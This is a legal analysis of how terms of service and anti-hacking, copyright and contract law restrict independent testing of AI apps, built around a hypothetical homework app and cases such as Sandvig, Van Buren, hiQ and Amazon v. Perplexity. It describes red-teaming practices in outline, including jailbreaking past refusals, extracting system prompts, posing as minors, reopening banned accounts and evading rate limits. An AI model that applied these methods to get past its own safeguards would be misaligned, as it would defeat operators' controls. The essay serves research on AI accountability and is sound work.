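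These clauses are meant to stop rivals from copying a product cheaply by training on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic also requires authorization before anyone trains a model on its outputs. But researchers train models for other reasons. For example, a team with ten thousand replies to grade might train a small classifier on a few hundred that people have graded, which would break all three companies' rules. A ban limited to models that compete with the company's own would still prohibit distillation by rivals but allow this kind of grading. It would also exclude safety researchers at rival AI companies if they used the results to improve their employer's product.

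Cognition and Luma AI are most restrictive about publication. Cognition's customers may not "publicly publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services", and Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026), dated January 15, contain the same words. Luma AI's clause is the same but omits "publicly".

The phrase "performance information" is vague. It plainly covers a table of scores and might cover a screenshot of one terrible answer. The ban on disclosing it is hard to reconcile with other terms in both contracts, which give the customer ownership of the output. Cognition also makes customers responsible for evaluating whether the output suits their purpose, but forbids them to tell the public how the product performed.

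A complete ban on publishing benchmarks is the hardest of these clauses to defend, particularly for a product that could hurt someone, because it suppresses good tests along with bad ones and leaves only the company's own figures in circulation. The reasonable argument for a benchmark clause is that bad tests mislead people. A rival can choose the tasks its own product does best, or a blogger can run each question once and publish the result as a fact. Even careful tests can go out of date within two months, as Kirgis and colleagues found with ChatGPT-5. But a company could instead require anyone who publishes a test to give the date, version, settings and number of runs, and to send it a copy two weeks before publication, which would expose bad benchmarks.

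Vaguer clauses can also restrict testing. Luma AI forbids using the service "in a manner otherwise detrimental to Luma's business", which could cover research for any sufficiently damning report. Anthropic's 2024 consumer terms prohibited conduct that, in the company's sole judgment, exposed it to any type of detriment, "including reputational harms". Cognition licenses its products to a customer "for its internal business purposes only", so a study intended for a journal may fall outside the licence even if the researcher breaks no specific prohibition. If she works under her university's licence, the university is responsible for what she does.

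### Are the applications' terms stricter?

The table compares Cognition's main agreement and Luma's terms with Anthropic's usage policy. "No express ban" means only that the document lacks such a clause. Cognition has a separate acceptable use policy, and Anthropic has separate terms of service.

| Method | Cognition, June 2026 | Luma AI, May 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security testing | No express ban | Forbidden | Needs the system owner's authorization |
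| Bypassing safeguards | No express ban | Forbids circumventing "access restrictions" | Needs Anthropic's authorization |
| Reverse engineering | Forbidden | Forbidden, except as law requires | No express ban |
| Automated use | No express ban | Forbidden | Forbids automated account creation and spam |
| False account details | No express ban | Forbidden | Forbids circumventing sign-up, and multiple accounts used for evasion |
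| Training AI on the output | Needs written approval | Forbidden | Needs authorization |
| Publishing benchmarks | Forbidden | Forbidden | No express ban |

The two applications' terms restrict publication more than the usage policy of the provider, Anthropic. They are not stricter on jailbreaking, which Anthropic explicitly bans, while Luma's term "access restrictions" may not cover content filters. Anthropic often forbids an activity unless the researcher has authorization, whereas Luma mostly forbids it unless a customer's individual order permits it.

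Application terms are stricter in some clauses of some contracts. Cognition, Luma and Character.AI are too few to show what is typical, and none of them is a tutor, legal assistant, search engine or health app. Luma also provides models, and its terms may reflect that.

There also seems to be no systematic count of anti-testing clauses across AI applications, although Newman and Sawicki have studied 86 products in work that bears on contract law. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* (2026) labels Luma's clause as common to 281 of 352 platforms, but that figure evidently covers some very broad type of restriction. Its examples from other platforms include Tinder's rule against displaying personal contact details and Mailchimp's rule against sending its content through another service. The number of platforms that forbid benchmarks could be far smaller.

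The model providers' terms are better documented. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI had in force in November 2025. They listed every clause in Anthropic's terms, then checked the other four companies' documents against that list. Anthropic's terms covered all 15 broad categories of restriction, OpenAI's 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's 8 and xAI's 7. The ranking is partly due to the method, because the categories came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own headings. It also counts topics rather than severity, so one vague sentence scores the same as a page of detailed rules.

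All five companies had rules against abusing their platforms, and these often covered breaching guardrails. Davidson and colleagues conclude that such rules would prohibit independent research into how easily guardrails fail, whether or not the researchers call it red teaming. That is slightly too strong for Anthropic, since a researcher can ask for authorization. But permission may be hard to get. For example, OpenAI's terms forbade national security uses without its review and approval, and the team found no link to a way to request that review.

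They also found restrictions on how testers can use models as instruments. Anthropic forbids systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A researcher who has Claude read transcripts and judge how distressed each real user was would want to confirm that her study falls under the safety exception. Google's rules were spread over several documents, which made it hard to tell which applied. Anthropic revises its usage policy every year, so a long study can begin under one version and finish under another.

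### How a provider's rules reach the user

A flow-down term requires the application company to pass the model provider's restrictions on to its users. The company can copy the provider's prohibitions into its own terms or refer users to the provider's documents. Users then face both companies' restrictions, so testing the application is at least as restricted as testing the base model.

DataRobot's *AI Policy* (version of October 9, 2026) is a clear example of the second method. DataRobot sells a platform on which businesses build and run AI applications using models from many providers. The policy binds free-trial users as well as paying customers. Anyone who uses a third party's product through DataRobot must follow that provider's terms "as though they were utilizing the product or service directly from such provider".

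The policy then lists the terms for each model. It lists seven documents for Claude bought from Anthropic, including the commercial terms, the usage policy and the list of supported regions. For Claude bought through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, it lists the same seven and four of Amazon's. A tester who wanted to jailbreak Claude on Bedrock would have to check these eleven documents as well as DataRobot's own. If she switched to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model on the same service, the model's open-source licence would replace Anthropic's documents.

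Because the list names the exact models DataRobot offers, she can at least test the same model through its API and compare the results.

The arrangement is less clear about permissions. One of the seven Anthropic documents is a responsible disclosure policy, which sets out how outsiders can report security flaws. If DataRobot's users must obey Anthropic's rules as though they were direct customers, perhaps they can also claim any protection Anthropic offers direct customers. But the clause mentions only "terms and restrictions" and does not waive any of DataRobot's own.

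Luma AI treats third parties' tools differently, making their use "subject to the third party's terms and conditions and not this Agreement". A researcher could therefore argue that Luma's ban on benchmarks does not cover a test of another company's tool inside Luma. The ban would still apply to everything around the tool, and the tool's maker might have its own ban. Luma also supplies models to other applications, and its *API Terms of Use* use the defined term "API User" for people who reach those models through a customer's product.

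### A standard permission for research

Davidson and colleagues propose that policymakers and research institutions press companies to add a standard "Research Use" addendum to their terms. The addendum would expressly permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, if the researchers had appropriate ethical oversight. It would follow the academic licences under which universities already use much proprietary software and data.

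A standard exception for testing would save researchers from interpreting each company's wording, and small application companies could adopt it without paying lawyers to draft their own. It would also address some of the companies' reasonable worries, since an ethics board can ask in advance how a team will handle dangerous output or whether the fictional teenage users it creates for testing will talk to real teenagers.

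The oversight condition would exclude many journalists, parents' groups and independent security researchers, who are among the people most likely to test a product like Brackenby but seldom have an ethics board. The proposal grew out of a study of five model providers, and a provider's addendum would not change an application company's terms. A provider could close that gap with a flow-down term requiring its customers to pass on the permission along with the prohibitions.

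## Can anti-hacking law be used against people who test AI products?

A company that objects to a test may accuse the tester of hacking, which can be a crime, as well as breach of contract. In the United States, the company would rely mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Congress passed the original version in 1984 to punish conduct that a House report compared to "breaking and entering". In 1996 it extended the law to computers used in interstate commerce, which today means almost any server on the internet, including Brackenby's. Judge John Bates traced this history in *Sandvig v. Barr* (D.D.C. 2020), a case about researchers who planned to break websites' terms.

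The provision that concerns testers makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or by exceeding authorized access. The first phrase roughly covers outsiders, such as a stranger who logs in to Brackenby with a stolen password, and the second roughly covers insiders, such as a pupil who logs in to her own account and then finds a way to open other pupils' essays.

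### When breaking the terms looked like a crime

Congress defined exceeding authorized access as using legitimate access to get or change information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". Much of the argument over terms of service is about what "entitled" means. If a computer's owner decides who is entitled to what, the owner can presumably attach conditions, such as giving a real name or looking up records only for work, and anyone who breaks a condition is not entitled to the information. Justice Department lawyers took this position in *Sandvig*, arguing that both employers' computer policies and websites' terms help set the limits of a person's access.

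Four federal appeals courts (the First, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits) had accepted the argument for employees, holding that a person who may use a computer for business exceeds that access by taking information for another purpose. The Second and Fourth Circuits had disagreed.

In 2008, prosecutors also brought CFAA charges over a breach of a website's terms. They charged Lori Drew, a Missouri woman who, with others, had used a MySpace profile of an invented 16-year-old boy to deceive a 13-year-old girl. The girl later killed herself. The CFAA charges depended on MySpace's rules against false information. A jury convicted Drew of misdemeanors, but the judge threw out the verdict in 2009 because a law that made any breach of terms a crime would be unconstitutionally vague. The prosecutors' theory would also have applied to a researcher who poses as a 15-year-old to test an app's settings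 for minors.

### The invented job seekers

Four academics and a nonprofit journalism group, First Look Media Works, sued the government in June 2016. They had not been charged with anything, but they wanted a court to rule in advance that the CFAA could not constitutionally apply to their research.

Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, planned to test whether hiring websites discriminate by race, gender or age. They would create profiles of fictitious job seekers, post fictitious vacancies, and compare how the sites ranked the candidates. They would label each profile and vacancy as not real and pay any fees the sites charged. They named LinkedIn, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo as targets, and admitted that the plan would break the sites' bans on false information or fake accounts.

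In March 2018 Judge Bates dismissed most of the case, including the claims that the law was too vague and that it let private companies write criminal law. He allowed only Wilson and Mislove to continue, and only on the claim that applying the CFAA to their research would violate their right to free speech.

The government replied that the two had no reason to fear prosecution. John Lynch, the head of the Justice Department's computer crime section, did not expect anyone to prosecute such research but testified that a prosecution was not "impossible". Bates decided that the threat was credible enough to hear the case.

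On March 27, 2020, he ruled that the research would not be a crime. He interpreted access without authorization to mean bypassing an "authentication gate", such as a password check, that verifies the user is the person entitled to the information. Wilson and Mislove would open their own accounts and log in with their own passwords, so they would not bypass a gate. He also concluded that breaking a public website's terms does not exceed authorized access.

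Bates reasoned that terms of service do not give fair warning of what is criminal, because they are long, few people read them and companies keep changing them. Making it a crime to break them, he wrote, would risk "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". He also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favor, and the principle that courts should prefer a reading that avoids a constitutional problem.

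Because Bates concluded that the research was not criminal, he had no reason to decide whether the Constitution protected it, and he dismissed the case as moot. *Sandvig* therefore did not establish a constitutional right to test websites. It is also a trial court's opinion, which may persuade other judges but does not bind them. Bates noted that breaking terms of service may still lead to civil liability under other laws.

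Bates also left open two questions that matter to testers. The first was whether a person who keeps using a website after a cease-and-desist letter does so without authorization. The second was whether using false or borrowed real-world credentials to reach private parts of a site would violate the CFAA, which came up because Wilson had once used borrowed business information to register with a job site.

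### Gates that are up or down

Fourteen months later, the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database, using his own password. His department allowed such searches only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to see the record and his reason for looking made no difference.

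Justice Amy Coney Barrett described the test as "gates-up-or-down". A person either can or cannot enter a computer, and either can or cannot enter a particular file, folder or database on it. This ended the theory that four appeals courts had accepted for employees. But in a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether a gate must be a technical barrier or can also be a contract.

The footnote matters because terms of service restrict people in different ways. Suppose Brackenby's terms allow pupils to use the app only for homework. Like the police department's rule, that term restricts the purpose of use, so after *Van Buren* it should not support a CFAA claim. A term that forbids anyone who evaluates AI products to open an account is harder to dismiss, because it is meant to keep the person out altogether. If a contract alone can make access unauthorized under the CFAA, that term might.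 Bates would have said that a contract cannot do this, but the Supreme Court has not ruled it out.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied the same idea to public web pages. hiQ Labs, a data company, was copying LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without logging in, and LinkedIn sent it a cease-and-desist letter. The court sided with hiQ in 2019 and again in 2022, after the Supreme Court had told it to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*. The judges reasoned that access can be "without authorization" only where people ordinarily need permission, as they do for password-protected pages. Anyone can view a public page, so a letter objecting to the access doesn't make it unauthorized. The ruling was preliminary, holding only that hiQ had raised serious questions about the CFAA, and LinkedIn later won on its contract claim.

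### Before the company objects

Brackenby requires an account but gives one to anybody who asks, as the job sites in *Sandvig* did. A tester who signs up, logs in with her own password and asks the app questions is in much the same position as Wilson and Mislove. Her purpose breaks the terms, and her invented name may too, but she sees only what the app shows any account holder, so a CFAA case against her would be weak.

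A false birth date probably does not change this. Anyone can type any date, so the age question does little to verify the user's identity. If the app asked for an identity document and she uploaded someone else's, her case would be closer to the one Bates declined to decide.

Jailbreaking is further from the decided cases. A model that refuses a request is not checking who the user is, so under Bates's test a prompt that gets past the refusal does not bypass an authentication gate. The company could reply that its system prompt is private, and that a tester who gets the model to recite it has obtained information she is not entitled to. But she obtained it by sending a message through the ordinary input box, not by opening a file, and the company's own software sent back the text. Relying on that reasoning alone would still be risky, because it extrapolates from cases about job sites and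 a police database.

Her position is much weaker if the app's tools can reach other people's data. If her message makes Brackenby fetch another pupil's essay, she has obtained information from a place her account was not supposed to reach, which *Van Buren* leaves criminal. A careful tester would open two accounts of her own and check whether one can reach the other's data. Using stolen credentials also changes the legal analysis. In December 2024 Microsoft sued, partly under the CFAA, a group that had evaded the safeguards on its AI services, but that group was using API keys stolen from Microsoft's customers.

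### After a ban or a letter

Suppose Brackenby's maker notices the tests, closes her account and writes to tell her to stay away, and she then opens another account. The most dangerous precedent for her would be the Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks in one place. With its users' consent, it sent promotional messages to their friends through Facebook. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the court held that Facebook could revoke Power's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorized access.

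The same court said in *Power Ventures* that a breach of a website's terms, "without more", does not violate the CFAA. For a tester in the western states, the letter could therefore turn a breach of terms into a violation. She could argue that an automated account closure with no explanation is much vaguer than a letter addressed to her, and that a company that still offers accounts to anyone has not really closed off access. Neither argument is certain to succeed.

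The *hiQ* ruling would help a tester more if the product needed no account, as with the ChatGPT website, which some researchers have tested while logged out. But a chatbot is not quite the same as a public web page, and the company's lawyers would point out that each message uses computing power the company pays for.

To sue under the CFAA, the company would also need to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year. This requirement may not protect her much, because the trial judge in the Amazon case described below accepted as losses the hours employees had spent detecting and blocking the unwanted software. At $100 an hour, one engineer would reach $5,000 in 50 hours. But the appeals court did not decide whether such costs count, and in *Van Buren* the Supreme Court described losses under the CFAA as technological harms, such as corrupted files.

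### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important recent ruling concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional assistant that can look for goods on Amazon and buy them. The assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, but Perplexity continued. The assistant did not identify itself to the website as an AI agent. If it had, Amazon could have blocked it.

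Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the company to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store. The Ninth Circuit set that order aside on August 4. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The customer accessed the store, using the assistant as a tool.

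Smith also worried that if Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, prosecutors might accuse the customers who used its assistant of helping. He doubted that Congress had meant to expose shoppers to that risk, and he invoked the rule of lenity, which courts apply to the CFAA in both civil and criminal cases.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Yona, a legal writer at FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that on September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the assistant and left the August ruling in place.

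The ruling offers little help to a tester who logs in to Brackenby herself, because she has plainly accessed it, whether she types each message or has an AI agent do it. The ruling is more useful to researchers who work through volunteers. For example, a parents' group could ask families to install a browser extension that sends researchers a copy of each conversation with the app. On Smith's reasoning, the pupils would be accessing Brackenby, not the researchers.

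An earlier decision supports that design. Meta sued BrandTotal, a company whose browser extension recorded what volunteers saw during normal use of Facebook. In 2022 a trial judge in California declined to extend the CFAA to this passive collection. Researchers would take more of a risk if their software sent its own test messages through the volunteers' accounts. Smith left open whether a company that exercised enough control over such a tool could itself be the one gaining access.

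Smith's opinion is deliberately narrow, covering one product on an early record, and he wrote that it does not create a new legal regime for AI agents. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a commentary on Eric Goldman's law blog, nevertheless calls it an important step in distinguishing *Power Ventures*. Smith also noted that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service, so volunteers could lose accounts that break an app's terms.

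State law is a separate risk. California's computer crime statute forbids knowingly accessing a computer "without permission" and allows private lawsuits. Amazon argued that the statute is broader than the CFAA in several ways, including that it doesn't require the company to show that anyone obtained information. Smith accepted that the statute's definition of access might be broader, but he rejected Amazon's state claim for the same reason as the federal one.

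### What federal prosecutors have promised

In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. It defined this as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. The work must be designed to avoid harm, and the findings must be used mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer.

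A researcher who shows that Brackenby's tool can leak essays fits this definition well. The definition may not cover a researcher who shows that the tool marks essays by pupils with Polish names more harshly, or one who studies how often the app gives bad advice to a distressed teenager, because neither bias nor bad advice is obviously a security flaw. Someone could argue that dangerous advice is a safety flaw and that fixing it protects users, but the definition requires a security flaw as well as a safety benefit.

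The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has made a similar argument about the copyright rules from which the Justice Department took its definition. The NTIA suggested that biased or discriminatory output might count as a "security flaw or vulnerability". The Copyright Office declined to adopt that reading in 2024, partly because nobody had formally requested it.

Another part of the 2022 policy gives bias researchers some protection. It tells prosecutors not to bring cases that rest only on a breach of a public website's terms, and one of its examples is creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites, which is close to what Wilson and Mislove planned. The gap in the definition therefore matters mainly to a tester who has bypassed a technical barrier or ignored a company's demand to stop. The policy allows prosecutors to consider a clear cease-and-desist letter.

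The department can change the 2022 policy, which does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue. Bates had refused to treat the department's earlier guidance as a guarantee, though that guidance was less explicit.

### Section 1201

Section 1201 concerns technical locks on copyrighted works. An AI company could argue that its software is a copyrighted work and that its login, usage limits and safeguards are the locks. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

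In the 2024 round, researchers and security groups asked for an exemption for research on AI "trustworthiness", including bias, discrimination and harmful output. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing it, and the Librarian followed her advice. Perlmutter called the research valuable and thought it probably did not infringe copyright, but she recommended refusal because she found that Section 1201 was not the obstacle to it.

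A person violates the section by bypassing, disabling or otherwise defeating a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. Such a measure ordinarily requires the user to supply information, such as a password, or apply a process to gain access. The Register considered three kinds of barrier.

| Barrier | How researchers get past it | Why the Register thought Section 1201 did not apply |
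|---|---|---|
| Account login | They open a new account, sometimes after a ban | A login is a real lock, but someone who enters valid credentials has not bypassed it |
| Rate limit | They add delays or vary the internet address they connect from | A limit tells users to hold back, and does not require them to supply anything to get in |
| Safeguards on prompts and replies | They word a request so that the model answers it | Countless prompts pass the safeguards, and the system does not appear to process a jailbreak prompt differently |

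The first of these findings shows that the two statutes can treat the same act differently. On the Register's reading, a tester who opens a second account after a ban does not violate Section 1201, but *Power Ventures* suggests that the tester could violate the CFAA. The Register added that she was finding only that the practice fell outside Section 1201, not approving of it. Breaking into a login system through a back door could still violate that section.

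The NTIA, which the Register must consult, agreed with her about new accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one use of jailbreaking. The NTIA would count it as circumvention if a researcher worded a request to make a model reveal a system prompt it was trained not to reveal. On the evidence she had, the Register thought this was unlikely to be circumvention.

The Register's findings would help a researcher sued by a company, but they do not bind a court. She often wrote that a violation was "unlikely", and she complained that the evidence was thin. She was unsure whether people who use a hosted chatbot ever gain access to the copyrighted model. She considered only hosted services, such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, so her findings may not apply to AI built into a phone or a toy.

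The refusal to grant an exemption probably harmed researchers less than it seems to. An exemption would not have stopped companies from closing their accounts. The Register discussed a researcher whom Midjourney had banned twice after he reported that it reproduced copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, and the Register saw no evidence that Midjourney had threatened a Section 1201 claim over the new accounts. She also warned that granting an exemption could imply that similar research without one was illegal.

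Exemptions last for three years, so the next set is due in October 2027. Researchers can ask again with better evidence, such as a legal threat that mentions Section 1201 or a project abandoned because of that section. They would also have to address the Register's doubts about authorizing people to bypass locks on servers they have no right to use. She pointed out that heavy use of an AI system costs its owner money, which could affect the free or cheap services the public relies on.

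### The United Kingdom

British testers have fewer precedents to rely on and no general defence for good-faith research. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence for people to try to gain access to a program or data when they know the access is unauthorised, even if they cause no loss. Authorisation depends on the consent of whoever controls access to the data, so an app's terms could be evidence of what its maker consented to.

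In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government would add a statutory defence to the Computer Misuse Act for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, as Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* reported. In February 2026 opposition members of a Commons committee proposed a clause that would have made ministers review the need for such a defence, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). The King's Speech in May placed the reform in a National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* called this "a genuine turning point" but said the test would be whether the defence was clear and workable.

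The plan that officials described privately that month was much narrower than researchers had hoped. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* quotes people briefed on the plan, who said the defence would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability, before confirming that it was real. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify. About 300 people hold that accreditation, in a sector that employs nearly 70,000.

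The proposal would barely help someone testing Brackenby from London, because talking to a homework app is not scanning. Even if it were, she would have to stop at the first dangerous reply, so she could not find out whether the app gives one such reply in ten or one in ten thousand. She would also have to run the tests herself instead of directing a student or a junior colleague. The proposal did not address whether an accredited researcher who uses an AI agent is still testing in person. The Home Office said in May that it was still refining the proposal.

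## What can a company do to a tester under contract law?

Breaking an app's terms of service is usually a breach of contract, though rarely a crime, and the company can sue over it. In a US court, the company must show that the tester agreed to a contract and broke one of its terms. To recover more than a token sum, it must also show that the breach caused a loss.

Suppose a researcher opens a Brackenby account posing as a fourteen-year-old, uses a script to send 600 distressed messages, and finds that the app mishandles three of them. She publishes the result, newspapers report it, and some parents cancel their subscriptions. If Brackenby's terms resemble Luma AI's, she has broken the rules against false details, automated use and publishing performance information. The company could easily prove the contract and the breach, but it would have great difficulty proving a loss.

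### Whether she agreed to anything

American courts require very little before they hold a website's user to its terms. The Ninth Circuit distinguishes three kinds of online contract, which Henderson and Lemley (2025) describe in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. The court enforces a clickwrap, where the user has to click to accept the terms, but not a browsewrap, where the terms are only posted somewhere on the site. A sign-in-wrap, which tells users near the sign-in button that using the service means accepting the terms, falls in between. Henderson and Lemley classed ChatGPT as a sign-in-wrap, while Claude required new users to accept its terms to create an account.

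Companies still fail to get users' valid agreement to their terms. The Ninth Circuit refused to send a lawsuit against the lending platform LendingTree to arbitration because the design of its websites had prevented "mutual assent" to the terms, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL*. Brackenby's tester should keep a screenshot of the sign-up page, though the page probably has a tick box, which would make it harder to argue that the tester never agreed.

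A tester is in a better position if the app works without an account. In January 2024 a California judge rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data, because Bright Data could reach public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in. The tester's argument is weaker if a chatbot links to its terms on the home screen, as ChatGPT does.

A contract also binds only the people who made it. A journalist who receives the 600 transcripts has made no promise to Brackenby's maker. The maker could still accuse him of inducing the researcher to break her promise, which is a separate civil wrong, but it would have to show that he did more than read what she sent him.

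### How hiQ lost

hiQ, the data company that won preliminary rulings against LinkedIn under anti-hacking law, lost the case in the end on the contract. In November 2022 Judge Edward Chen ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles, and also by using contractors who logged in through fake accounts to check the data. A month later the two companies agreed to a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent order to stop. hiQ also conceded that LinkedIn could establish liability under the CFAA, partly over the fake accounts, though that concession binds nobody else.

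The case is uncomfortably close to that of the invented pupil, because hiQ's contractors gave LinkedIn false identities, which its terms forbade, and the judge found a breach. But hiQ was building a commercial product from LinkedIn's pages, and the parties negotiated the $500,000 themselves, so the figure is a poor guide to what a court would award against a researcher.

### Terms that copyright law may override

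Henderson and Lemley think many AI terms are hard to enforce even against people who clearly accepted them. Contract law is state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or preempts, state-law rights equivalent to copyright. AI companies probably own no copyright in much of what their terms protect. The Copyright Office will not register text that a machine wrote from a simple prompt. Henderson and Lemley expect that model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, won't qualify for copyright either, because no person chooses them individually and they are largely functional. A company that forbids users to copy its model's replies may therefore be using a contract to give itself a right that Congress withheld.

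Whether a court would accept this depends on its location. Under the Seventh Circuit's 1996 decision in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, copyright law almost never overrides a contract, because the user's agreement is an extra element that a copyright claim does not require. Many courts follow that decision. The Second Circuit took a different view in a 2022 case. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law overrode its contract claim because the claim was an attempt to control copying.

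Judge William Alsup went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, decided in May 2024. X, formerly Twitter, had sued Bright Data for scraping public posts and selling them. Applying a test called conflict preemption, Alsup decided that enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of the Copyright Act. He wrote that X "would entrench its own private copyright system". Users had given X only a non-exclusive licence to their posts, which carried no right to stop others from copying them. The terms would also have eliminated fair use and restricted the copying of facts that Congress meant to leave free, such as user names and likes.

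That was one trial judge's opinion, and it did not end the case. Alsup later let X file a narrower complaint about the strain that scraping put on its servers, a harm unrelated to copyright. Brackenby's maker could make the same complaint about the researcher's script, although 600 messages would cause very little strain.

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on training a competing model to be the AI terms least likely to hold up in court, because they closely resemble the terms in the Genius case. They think "responsible use" terms, such as bans on writing malicious code or impersonating real people, are more likely to hold up, since courts may see them as protecting the public instead of controlling copies. Even these could fail if other judges adopt Alsup's reasoning.

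This result is awkward for testers because bans on jailbreaking and on asking for self-harm instructions look much more like responsible-use terms than like restrictions on copying, and they obstruct safety testing more than almost anything else in the terms. The argument is more useful to a researcher who breaks an anti-distillation clause by training a small classifier on an app's replies. Courts disagree about whether a contract can forbid reverse engineering. Trade secret law expressly allows reverse engineering, and in 1988 the Fifth Circuit held that federal law overrode a state statute enforcing a contractual ban on decompiling software.

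System prompts may be an exception to this argument. People write them, so a long one could have the copyright protection that a model's replies lack. A tester who published all of Brackenby's prompt might face a copyright claim and have to argue fair use.

Even if every court adopted the argument, a company could still refuse to serve someone or close her account. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, model creators had enforced their terms only by suspending accounts, and none had sued for money or an injunction. They suspect that one reason is that AI companies scrape other people's websites, often against those sites' terms, so a strong precedent for enforcing such terms would hurt them. Brackenby's maker scrapes nothing, so it doesn't have that reason to avoid suing, though it also has much less money for lawyers.

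### What the company lost

If each message cost Brackenby's maker two cents in model fees, the script cost it $12. The hours its engineers spent investigating might add a few thousand dollars. The cancelled subscriptions could be worth far more, but those parents left because of the researcher's report, which was accurate.

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had criticized the platform for hosting hate speech and disinformation. X said the group had broken its terms of service by scraping posts, and sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. Kolodny reported in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* that X had accused the group of a "scare campaign" to drive advertisers away. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that the "case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech".

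X had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to prove that the reports were false. Breyer would not let it collect the same damages through a contract claim, because the advertisers had reacted to the reports, not the scraping. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, had argued in a joint brief that companies should not be able to recover for reputational harm alone under a contract claim.

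An older undercover investigation had a similar outcome. In 1992 two ABC television reporters used false résumés to get jobs at Food Lion, a supermarket chain, and secretly filmed how it handled meat. A jury awarded the chain more than $5.5 million, but only $2 remained after the Fourth Circuit ruled in 1999. The court held that Food Lion could not recover damages for the effects of the broadcast without meeting the standard for defamation. The false résumés are a fair parallel to the invented pupil, although the $2 was for trespass and disloyalty, not for breach of a website's terms.

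X has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The judges seemed skeptical at the hearing, and one questioned the contract damages, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

Gurakar co-wrote an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had joined the brief, describing the ruling as a victory for the right to criticize platforms without fear of retaliatory lawsuits. That description is somewhat generous, because the ruling depended on the damages X chose to seek. A company that asked only for its $12 and an order to stop the script would be harder to portray as punishing speech.

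Companies can also try to avoid the problem by fixing the damages in advance. Since November 2024, X's terms have set damages at $15,000 per million posts for anyone who views or collects more than a million in a day. US courts generally enforce such a clause if the loss was hard to predict and the figure was a reasonable estimate of it. Brackenby's maker could probably collect a few cents for each automated message, but $10,000 for each published test would look like a penalty.

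### Stopping the lawsuit, or the testing

Breyer dismissed X's state-law claims under California's law against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), suits that punish people for speaking out. The law lets a defendant ask a judge to strike such a claim early. The law firm O'Melveny (2025) explains that the judge first considers whether the claim arises from protected conduct, such as speaking on a public issue. If it does, the company must show that it has a probability of winning. A defendant who succeeds can usually recover her legal fees.

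This protection became a little weaker in October 2025. Until then, a defendant in the Ninth Circuit who lost such a motion could appeal at once. *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal* (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the court unanimously ended that right but left the law available in federal cases for now. A tester whose motion fails may therefore have to defend the whole case before she can appeal. Many states have weaker laws or none, and some federal courts outside the Ninth Circuit will not apply these state laws. A company could also leave her article out of the complaint and sue only over the script and the false birth date.

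The company might ask for an injunction, a court order to stop, instead of money. The order against hiQ suggests that a court could forbid the researcher to use scripts and fake accounts again. An order forbidding publication would be much harder to get, because American courts are very reluctant to block speech in advance, though they sometimes do so to enforce confidentiality agreements.

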